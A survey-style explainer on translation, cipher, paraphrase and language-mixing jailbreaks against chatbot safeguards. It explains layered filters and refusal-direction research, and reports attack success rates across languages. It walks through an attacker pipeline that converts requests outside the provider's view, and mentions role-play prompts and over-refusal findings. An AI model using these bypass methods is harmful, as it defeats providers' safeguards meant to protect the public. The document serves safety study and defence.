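# Translation, Cipher and Paraphrase Attacks on AI Safeguards, and Whether Filtering in One Language Stops Them

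## How chatbot safeguards work and where translation enters

Translation, cipher and paraphrase attacks are attempts to get a chatbot to give help that its provider has forbidden. The attacker keeps the meaning of a request but changes its form, for example by translating it into Zulu, encoding it in Morse code or rewriting it in an unusual style. An attack works when the chatbot's language model can still interpret the request but the safeguards around the model fail to detect it.

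A large language model learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Because that writing includes many languages, notations and styles, the model acquires some ability in many of them. Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, then add safeguards to keep the model from helping with, for example, biological weapons or hacking. They use several layers of safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. Security engineers call this defence-in-depth, and according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), AI developers are adopting it to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

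### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Suppose a provider has forbidden its chatbot to explain how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. This harmless request stands in for a dangerous one. A user types, "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?"

The request may first meet an input filter, which is one kind of guard. A guard is a separate classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories) that judges requests, answers or actions and can block them. In the simplest case it labels each request safe or unsafe, as the guard in *AfriGuard* (2026) does for English and ten African languages. Developers train guards on labelled examples, many of them machine-generated. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers started from a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content, the "constitution", and used it to generate large amounts of training text. They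 also used large pools of harmless requests and answers to keep false alarms down. A wax filter built this way would have been trained on thousands of questions about wax and linen, along with harmless related questions, such as how to make candles. It would very probably block the user's sentence.

If the request gets through, the model reads it together with the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the provider. The safeguard at this stage is refusal training, in which developers show the model many harmful requests and adjust it until it declines them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of a model released in September 2026, lists synthetic text, real user traffic and semi-synthetic cases among the training examples for biology. OpenAI also trained the model against known styles of attack. It kept this training separate from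 that of its classifiers so that the two layers would be less likely to fail on the same requests. The separation is sensible, but both layers may still miss the same question in Zulu if both sets of training data consist mostly of plain English.

The last layer that runs during a conversation is the output filter, a guard that checks the model's answer. In Anthropic's 2025 design, it checks only the answer and does so as the model writes, so it can cut the answer off partway. Some newer guards, called exchange classifiers, evaluate the answer together with the request, and others examine the numbers the model computes internally.

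Providers seldom run their most careful guard on everything, because it costs too much. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that smaller, faster classifiers choose which content the company's slower reasoning guard will assess. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra uses a quick classifier to decide whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model classifies the answer using a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar system for cybersecurity, in which a small probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks relevant to the topic on to a trained language-model classifier. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model then answers the requests that this system flags.

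Staging guards this way saves money, but the more thorough guard checks only what the cheaper one sends it. If the first stage classifies a question in Morse code as noise, the second stage never receives it.

Slower safeguards operate behind the live ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" after refusals and classifiers, and OpenAI can review, restrict or ban an account once its monitoring passes certain risk thresholds. Attackers who repeatedly trigger the filters therefore risk restrictions or a ban, but they run much less risk if their requests seem unremarkable, since those requests add little to the record against the account.

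### The languages of the safeguards

Developers can train each of these layers on any language, but in practice English comes first. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available guard for 46 languages, began as an English collection of harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, which its developers then translated with other models. The guard in *CREST* (2025) was trained on examples in 13 widely used languages, and its developers rely on similarities between languages to make it work in 100.

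Those guards were designed to cover many languages, but the wider field has paid less attention to the matter. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as much safety research on English as on Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language. It also examined the leading models on a popular public ranking. Of the 24 whose developers had published a system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. This count covers only what developers disclosed in early 2025, and some may have done more than they reported.

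Recent practice is better, but the mismatch remains. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It tested the model's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and the model averaged 94.0% correct. An average can hide a poor score in one language, and a language missing from the published safety test may still appear in the training data. Even so, Anthropic has published evidence of competence in many more languages than it has published evidence of refusal. A model's coverage gap is the set of inputs that it understands but its safeguards do not reliably recognise.

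### Jailbreaks, success rates and over-refusal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Providers most fear a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because an attacker has to devise it only once. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. Many take considerable effort. Some use a second model to refine a prompt repeatedly, and others spread the request across a long conversation. Converting a request into another form, such as another language, takes little effort by comparison. It is also a natural candidate for a universal jailbreak, because any sentence can be translated.

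Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If an attacker sends 100 forbidden wax questions in Morse code and gets usable instructions for 30, the rate is 30%. The rate depends on how researchers set up the test.

A model's measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had built to defeat its earlier systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those earlier systems, refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns against inferring much about ordinary use from Sol's low figure, because the prompts were selected for beating models like Sol. It also tested the models without the classifiers that surround them in production.

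An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are rarely independent, but more tries still raise the chance of success, so OpenAI also reports how often a model withstands every attempt in a series. Other researchers report a best-of-suite rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in a fixed set succeeds. This rate is never lower than that of the best single attack in the set, so the two are not directly comparable.

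A person, or more often another model, then judges whether an answer was harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two automated judges from different model families. Their verdicts largely matched on whether a model had refused a harmless request, but differed substantially on whether it had complied with a harmful one. Attack success rates from different judges may therefore differ even when the models behaved alike.

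Some harmful requests succeed with no attack at all. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests in the seven-language test when used through Anthropic's programming interface without standing instructions. About one plain request in 19 therefore drew a response that counted as harmful under the test's deliberately strict grading. The harmless share rose to 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site, where standing instructions apply. Mia and colleagues argue for this reason that an attack's success rate against a defended model can mislead on its own. A new filter should get credit only for stopping requests that the model would not have refused anyway.

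Blocking every request would bring the attack success rate to zero, so safeguards also need to be measured on over-refusal, which means blocking or declining harmless requests. OpenAI reports a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that measured both. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. The people who make such harmless requests are probably mostly biologists and students. A filter for unusual languages or codes involves the same trade-off, and its mistakes would mainly affect people who use those forms for ordinary reasons.

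### The attacker's pipeline

An attacker can change the form of a request in several ways. One is to translate it into a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training, for example under 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Another is to rewrite it with an encoding or a cipher. An encoding, such as Morse code or Base64 (which represents data with 64 printable characters), follows a public rule. A cipher's rule may depend on a private key. For example, if the key is "move each letter one place forward", "wax" becomes "xby". In both cases, anyone who knows the rule and any key can recover the exact original.

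A paraphrase expresses the same thing in different words, usually in the same language. "Something has dripped from the candlestick onto my best linen; what will lift it?" is a paraphrase of the wax question. No rule can recover the original wording from it. Translation is somewhere between a code and a paraphrase. Translating a text from English into another language and back preserves most of the meaning but seldom the same words, so the result tends to be a paraphrase.

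With a low-resource language, the attack on the wax rule has four steps.

| Step | What happens to the wax question | Where | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | The attacker pastes the English question into a free translator and copies the Zulu version | The attacker's device or another company's server | Nothing |
| Send | The Zulu question goes to the chatbot, where the input filter and then the model read it | The provider's servers | The question, in Zulu |
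| Receive | The model answers in Zulu and the output filter reads the answer | The provider's servers | The answer, in Zulu |
| Convert back | The attacker pastes the answer into the translator and reads it in English | The attacker's device or another company's server | Nothing |

The first and last steps take place out of the provider's sight, so it never receives the English question, which its filters would have recognised, or the English answer. It sees only a short conversation in Zulu, which looks like one that a Zulu speaker with wax on a tablecloth would have. The translation company sees two unrelated snippets of text and has no particular reason to connect them with a chatbot.

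An encoding attack needs no outside company, since the attacker can convert the text with a few lines of code on their own computer. With a private cipher, the model has to learn the rule, and if the attacker explains it in the conversation, the provider receives the explanation too. After a paraphrase, the answer may arrive in ordinary English, which needs no conversion back and is the form the output filter handles best.

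If a chatbot's safeguards cover a rarely used form of input poorly, the gap is a small problem for the provider while only the usual users of that form encounter it, because few of them want anything harmful. It becomes a general problem once a free tool can convert any request into that form and convert the answer back. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) argued this for languages such as Zulu. The chatbot's protection against a determined user then depends on the least protected form that its model can still read and answer well.

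A provider could also use translation defensively, by converting every incoming request into a canonical form (a single standard form, usually plain English) and having its filter judge the converted copy. The filter would then receive the Zulu question about wax in English and stop it, just as it stops the original. For this to work, the converter has to recognise whatever form the attacker picked and preserve the meaning, for every request and at a price the provider will pay. The main open question about this family of attacks is whether such conversion stops them or only moves the weakness elsewhere.

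## Why a model understands requests that its safeguards miss

Whether a plain English version of a request can restore a chatbot's safeguards depends on why they fail when the request is in Zulu or Morse code. The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of that spring. Refusal training uses far less text than pretraining, the initial training on a large body of writing, and the text comes in a narrower range of forms. The model therefore learns to understand forms of text that refusal training never covers, and in those forms it may follow an instruction that it would decline in ordinary English. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation, because the ability to follow instructions carries over to unfamiliar kinds of input better than the habit of refusing does.

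Mismatched generalisation differs from competing objectives, where an attacker exploits the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, for example by insisting that the answer start with an enthusiastic yes. Translations and ciphers rely mainly on mismatched generalisation, though attackers can combine the two. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to such combinations, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can, when combined, produce a request that its safety training doesn't cover.

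The clearest test case in *Jailbroken* was Base64. The paper used 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own safety testing, with every reply labelled by hand. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of the requests when they were in plain English, 9% when they were encoded in Base64, and 34% when they were encoded and also asked for a reply in Base64. The gap between the last two figures suggests that a model also takes cues for refusal from the opening words of its own answer, and that encoding the answer weakens those cues.

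The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to the full Base64 attack only 3% of the time, but it rarely refused. In 91% of cases it neither refused nor answered, apparently because it could not decode the request.

### The coverage gap as a set difference

The contrast between the two models helps to make the coverage gap precise. Let U be the set of inputs that a model understands well enough to answer usefully, and let S be the set of inputs in which its safeguards would reliably recognise a harmful request. The gap is the set difference

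G = U \ S,

which contains every input that belongs to U and not to S. A deployed chatbot has several safeguards, so S is the union of what refusal training, the input filter and the output filter each cover. A new guard shrinks the gap only where it covers inputs that the other layers miss.

Text that a model cannot read falls outside the gap between what the model understands and what its safeguards cover. In 2023, ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, was close to unreadable for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. GPT-4's replies to ROT13 requests were unclear 62% of the time and harmful 16% of the time, and Claude's were unclear 91% of the time. If a later model learned to read ROT13 fluently, its safeguards would miss requests in ROT13 unless the developer had extended them to cover it. Base64 entered the gap in this way between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.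 Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would keep learning to read more forms of text, so scale alone could widen the gap.

A model's safeguards and its understanding can both extend only partly to a language or encoding. GPT-4 refused 66% of the Base64 requests, so its refusal training had partly carried over. A model may also recognise the topic of a question in Hausa but garble the answer.

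The same mismatch appears when models wrongly refuse harmless requests. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none of the equivalents in Swahili. This is consistent with a model reacting more to particular English wordings than to meaning. Google's Gemini refused none in either language, so not every model shows this asymmetry. Researchers cannot tell from replies alone whether a model fails to notice harm in Swahili or notices it but does not refuse. To find out, they have to examine the internals of models whose weights are public.

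### Refusal directions across languages

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. Such a list fixes a point in space, much as two coordinates fix a point on a map. To find a refusal direction, researchers record the activations for many harmful and many harmless requests, average each group and subtract:

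r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Subtracting the average of the harmless requests from the average of the harmful ones gives an arrow from the harmless cluster to the harmful one, and a new request's score is how far along that arrow it lies. Suppose each request were represented by only two numbers, and forbidden questions about wax averaged (6, 2) while permitted questions about candle-making averaged (1, 2). The arrow would be (5, 0), so the score would depend only on the first number.

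*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Removing that direction from the activations made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The single direction is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. However, steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

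In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether other languages share the English refusal direction, using harmful and harmless requests translated into 13 languages and several families of open models. Erasing the English direction made the models far more compliant in the other languages too. Erasing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90%. The languages in which a model refuses reliably therefore seem to share one refusal mechanism.

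One paper suggests that translated attacks still succeed because harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English, which weakens the signal that distinguishes them. Its figures fit this explanation only loosely. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Although German had the lower separation of the two non-English languages, the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German, compared with 82.9% in Yoruba.

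Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the Belarusian rate to about 1%, but the Bashkir and Tajik rates only to 41% and 43%.

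Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had much less effect on refusal. Erasing the Tajik direction did raise compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, so Ivanova's conclusion that these directions do not reliably change refusal in any language is a little too strong. The Bashkir signal most resembled the English one several layers later than the layer used in the test, and the Tajik signal several layers earlier. Researchers who examine one fixed layer may therefore underestimate what a model has detected.

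### Registering harm without refusing it

When a model answers a harmful question in Sinhala, either its internal representations don't distinguish the question from a harmless one, or they do and the model still fails to refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 23 languages grouped by their share of Common Crawl. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group.

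The researchers then computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score the low-resource requests. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request still had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. (This measure is called AUC, and guessing gives 50%.) But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. In the two-number example, suppose the model refuses when the first number is at least 4. English wax questions average 6, so the model usually refuses them. If Zulu wax questions average 3 and harmless Zulu questions average 0, the model answers most questions of both kinds, even though their scores are easy to tell apart.

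Interventions supported this interpretation. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, although low-resource languages required adding it more strongly. Aziz and colleagues also built a small classifier that uses the activations to determine whether to add the direction or erase it. They set its cut-off using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Average refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, while 12.7% of harmless requests were refused.

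The paper's title overstates its evidence. Its more careful conclusion is that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. The failures that remained after the intervention differed by model. In Gemma, 93.7% were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier had labelled correctly but the model still answered after the direction was added, so moving the cut-off would not fix them.

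Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found the same pattern in some languages and a deeper failure in others. Their benchmark pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, so that a classifier cannot sort them by style. It covers 18 languages in four tiers, running from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4. Every request appears in four forms:

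- plain translation
- code-switching, which translates only the phrase that makes the request harmful
- transliteration, which spells the translated request in another script
- translationese, which results from translating the request out of English, back again and out once more

This makes 55,440 prompts, which the researchers ran on versions of Llama, Qwen and Aya with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

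Llama mostly refused in 80% of the combinations of language and form in Tier 1 and 75% in Tier 2, but in only 31% in Tier 3. To see why, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the first three tiers, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the model usually complied. The researchers call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the model represents the harm but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. In Tier 4, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu fell towards chance in the late layers, so the representation of harm itself had broken down there.

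They also measured the angles between the directions that encode harm in English and those that encode it in each other language. At 0° the directions coincide, and at 90° they have nothing in common. The angles were 40° to 65° even for the other Tier 1 languages, and about 85° to 90° for Tier 4 languages.

These measurements all used plain translation. The researchers also propose that code-switching works by disrupting how the model identifies the language, but they infer this from the attack's success rates and did not measure it directly inside the model. Their behavioural results show that a language's resource level only partly explains whether an attack succeeds. On Aya, transliteration succeeded with 98% of requests in Korean and none in French.

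It is also unclear how much of the text in the lowest tier belongs in the coverage gap. Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a success, and they checked coherence only by language, characters and length. A model that does not understand a request in Guaraní is unlikely to refuse it. Before any intervention, Aziz and colleagues' models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing among the four options gives 25%. The test measures knowledge rather than reading, but scores this low suggest that some of the missing refusals involve text the models barely understand. Such text lies outside U and would enter the gap only when a stronger model learned to read it.

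### How much of the English signal survives

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the loss directly in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an existing set of harmful questions. They then wrote a localised version of each, with the same intent but in the idiom and setting of the community. The resulting dataset is called LoDNA. For each language, the researchers computed the direction from harmless to harmful requests and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

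retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

A share of 100% means that the full English signal is present, 0% means that none of it is, and a negative share means that the signal points the other way. In the Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10% in every case except Llama in Swahili, where it was 27.3%. Mistral's share in Swahili was −7.4%. Localising the questions changed little, as the literal and localised directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (1 means identical). Unfamiliar phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain the loss.

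These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. Part of the difference is only apparent, because a small gap in scores can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English and half a point above them in Hausa, the retained share is 5%, but a classifier can still sort the Hausa requests well if scores within each group vary little. This cannot explain negative shares, which mean that harmful requests score below harmless ones on average. The LoDNA study reports a share of −1.1% for Qwen2.5 on literal Swahili, while Aziz and colleagues found sorting far above chance in every language they tested, including Swahili.

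Differences in method may explain the rest. Oppong and colleagues used only the English direction and took their main figures from layer 16 in every model. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose, for each model, the layer where erasing the direction reduced refusal most.

The LoDNA study is also correlational, because its researchers did not alter the activations to see whether refusals returned. The models often repeated themselves, switched language or produced corrupted Amharic script, so poor comprehension may account for some of the lost signal. It cannot account for all of it, since in one example Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

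### When English is the weaker language

The internal evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Outside researchers can study commercial systems only through their replies. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analysed such replies with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The test-takers were 61 configurations of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Configurations of the same model differed only in how much randomness their settings allowed. Each configuration received 315 harmful requests 10 times in each of 10 languages, which produced about 1.9 million responses in total.

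The method splits the chance of a safe response into four main hidden, or latent, quantities.

| Symbol | What it measures | With the wax question |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's safety robustness in general | A model with a high θ seldom gives forbidden wax advice in any language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | A vaguely worded wax question gets past more models |
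| γ | The difficulty that a language adds to every request | Models handle all requests less safely in that language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of one request in one language | The wax question succeeds in Thai more often than β and γ predict |

The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model has two supporting terms: α sets how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and δ adjusts a model's robustness for a particular language. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero. With α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0.5, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. If Javanese adds a γ of 0.4 and a τ of 0.6, and δ stays at zero, the chance drops to σ(0.5), or 62%.

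Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, the result that most challenges the usual account. They were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models more often followed the expected pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

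The 22 configurations include the same model at several settings, so they represent fewer distinct systems than the count suggests. With one configuration per model, the reversal appears in 6 of 16 models. It does not seem to result from models failing to understand the other languages. Only 2.2% of the Grok replies that the researchers audited showed incomprehension, and after correcting for those, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than every low-resource language. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations showed the reversal, but eight fewer of them were Grok than on the first dataset and eight were from OpenAI, so the choice of requests affects which models show it.

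Mismatched generalisation does not predict this reversal, and Zhang and colleagues offer no mechanism for it. One untested possibility is that when a developer trains a model to be more permissive, mostly with English examples, the permissiveness carries over to Bengali as poorly as refusal does in other models.

The other results are closer to the usual account. After adjusting for each language's general effect, 44% of the requests examined were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although bad translations caused some of the extreme values, including one where "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car".

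### What the explanations imply for a repair

Studies of open models mostly find that the refusal mechanism survives translation but receives too weak a signal. The right repair depends on where the signal is lost, and the studies differ on this. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) analyzes the possibilities mathematically, treating refusal as a readout, a weighted sum of the model's activations that triggers a refusal above some threshold. If a different weighting would ignore the change of language and keep the harm signal, the developer only has to recalibrate the readout. If the effects of language and harm are too entangled for any weighting to separate, the developer has to change the model's representations. In a middle case, a perfect weighting exists but amplifies noise so much that it is unsafe to use. Most of the paper's tests used synthetic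 data. The one real multilingual model tested fell into the middle case, as the exact correction did harm on new data while a milder one did not.

Aziz and colleagues' results favour recalibration, which takes little work when a few dozen examples per language are enough. It requires access to the model's activations, which the provider of a closed model has but an outside customer usually does not. *Minionese* points to recalibration for Tier 3 languages such as Hindi and to retraining for Tier 4. The two studies point to different fixes for Yoruba, where Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal and Ifebi and colleagues found almost none. Both findings could be right, because the first concerns the model's middle layers and the second its late layers. A developer would have to test the specific model before choosing between recalibration and retraining.

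Either repair probably needs some data in the target language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that what a model learns about safety in high-resource languages does not transfer reliably to other languages without training examples in them. *Jailbroken* adds that guards need "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. A guard that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful Base64 request even if the model behind it detects the harm.

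The item-response results suggest a different priority for models like Grok, whose developer would gain most from improving refusals in English. Translating every request into English before such a model receives it might make the model refuse less often. A separate guard that checks the English translation could still block the request.

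## Translating the request and translating the answer back

In 2023, Yong and colleagues at Brown University ran the translation attack against GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public set of test requests, into twelve languages. They then sent the translations to GPT-4 and used Google Translate again to turn its responses back into English.

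People then sorted the answers into bypasses, refusals and unclear answers. An answer counted as a bypass if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or gave at least one step towards it. It counted as a refusal if it declined the request or claimed not to know the language. Everything else was unclear, including nonsense and harmless misreadings. The twelve languages were split into three tiers of four by how much text researchers have in each.

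| Language | Tier | Bypass | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low-resource | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low-resource | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Low-resource | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guaraní | Low-resource | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Mid-resource | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Mid-resource | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Mid-resource | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
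| Ukrainian | Mid-resource | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
| Hindi | High-resource | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | High-resource | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin Chinese | High-resource | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | High-resource | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English (no translation) | | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is higher than any in the table. It is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Measured the same way, the rate was 21.9% for the four mid-resource languages and 11.0% for the four high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, treats the contrast between low-resource and high-resource languages as early evidence that safety training does not carry over evenly across languages.

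GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, yet attacks in Zulu succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks in Hmong. Two-thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear, and an unclear answer is no more useful to an attacker than a refusal. In low-resource languages, GPT-4 sometimes repeated phrases until the text made no sense, or translated the request instead of answering it. It also misread some requests, for example by mistaking a computer script for the script of a play.

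Even so, the attack was cheap and took almost no skill. Google charged about two US cents to translate 1,000 characters and covered 77 low-resource languages. AIM, a role-play prompt that was then the top-voted entry on a jailbreak-sharing website, worked on 55.8% of the same requests in English, only slightly more than translation into Zulu did without a jailbreak prompt. AIM's answers were more detailed, though, probably because GPT-4 wrote better in English.

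### Accidental and deliberate exposure

A Bengali speaker who asks a chatbot about self-harm in Bengali encounters the same weak safeguards as an attacker, without trying to evade them. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguished this accidental exposure from deliberate attack. The paper introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English into nine languages. Zhang and colleagues later used the same set for their item-response study.

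Deng and colleagues sent the translated request alone in the accidental scenario and attached the AIM prompt in English in the deliberate one. The distinction concerns the user's intentions more than the text, since an attacker who sends a plain translation sends the same text as an innocent Bengali speaker would. They then translated the answers into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to evaluate them.

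| Condition | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English, request alone | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource languages, average, request alone | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Low-resource languages, average, request alone | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| Best of three low-resource languages, request alone | 35.2% | 22.9% |
| English, with AIM | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Nine other languages, average, with AIM | 80.9% | 40.7% |
| Best of nine languages, with AIM | 99.4% | 79.1% |

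Translation and the AIM jailbreak prompt reinforced each other. AIM alone raised GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses in English to 28.3%, and translating the harmful request added about 12 percentage points on average. The amount of text available in a language mattered less when AIM was used, perhaps because the prompt largely determined how the model responded.

Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, but an attacker choosing among low-resource languages succeeded with 79% of requests in one study and 22.9% in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages. Deng and colleagues' low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while the Brown team had Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Both studies tested Bengali and found similar rates, 12.7% and 13.3%, despite using different requests, translators and judges. But the Brown team classed Bengali as mid-resource,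 so the two papers' "low-resource" rates cover different categories of language.

### Mixing languages within a request

An attacker can also mix words from several languages in one request. *Multilingual Blending* (2024) tested such prompts. On GPT-4o, the highest success rate for requests in a single language was 5.83%, in Greek and Filipino. The rate reached 13.45% for mixtures of high-resource languages and 34.17% for mixtures that included lower-resource ones. Mixing about four languages worked best. Adding more lowered the rate, possibly because the model could no longer interpret the request.

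A related technique, the "sandwich attack", surrounds a harmful question in one low-resource language with innocent questions in others. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) describes the attack and cites a 50% success rate reported by its developers in 2024.

Code-switching leaves most of the request in English. Ifebi and colleagues found that it stayed effective even in their lowest tier of languages, plausibly because the model can still process most of the sentence well.

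A request that changes language every few words is easier to flag than one translated into a single language. But many people mix languages every day, including speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, so a provider that blocked all mixed text would block them too.

### Single requests and whole conversations

By 2026 plain translation had become much less reliable against some commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski, at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. All seven were well behind the leading models when the paper appeared in May 2026. They used Google Translate to put MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, then translated them back and kept only the 47 requests whose back-translations matched the original English unusually well.

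Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of these requests in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that language affects whether an answer makes sense but does not determine whether it is harmful. However, their test for an effect on harm narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.089), and a sample of 47 requests is small enough to miss a modest effect. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, which suggests that language has a small effect on harm.

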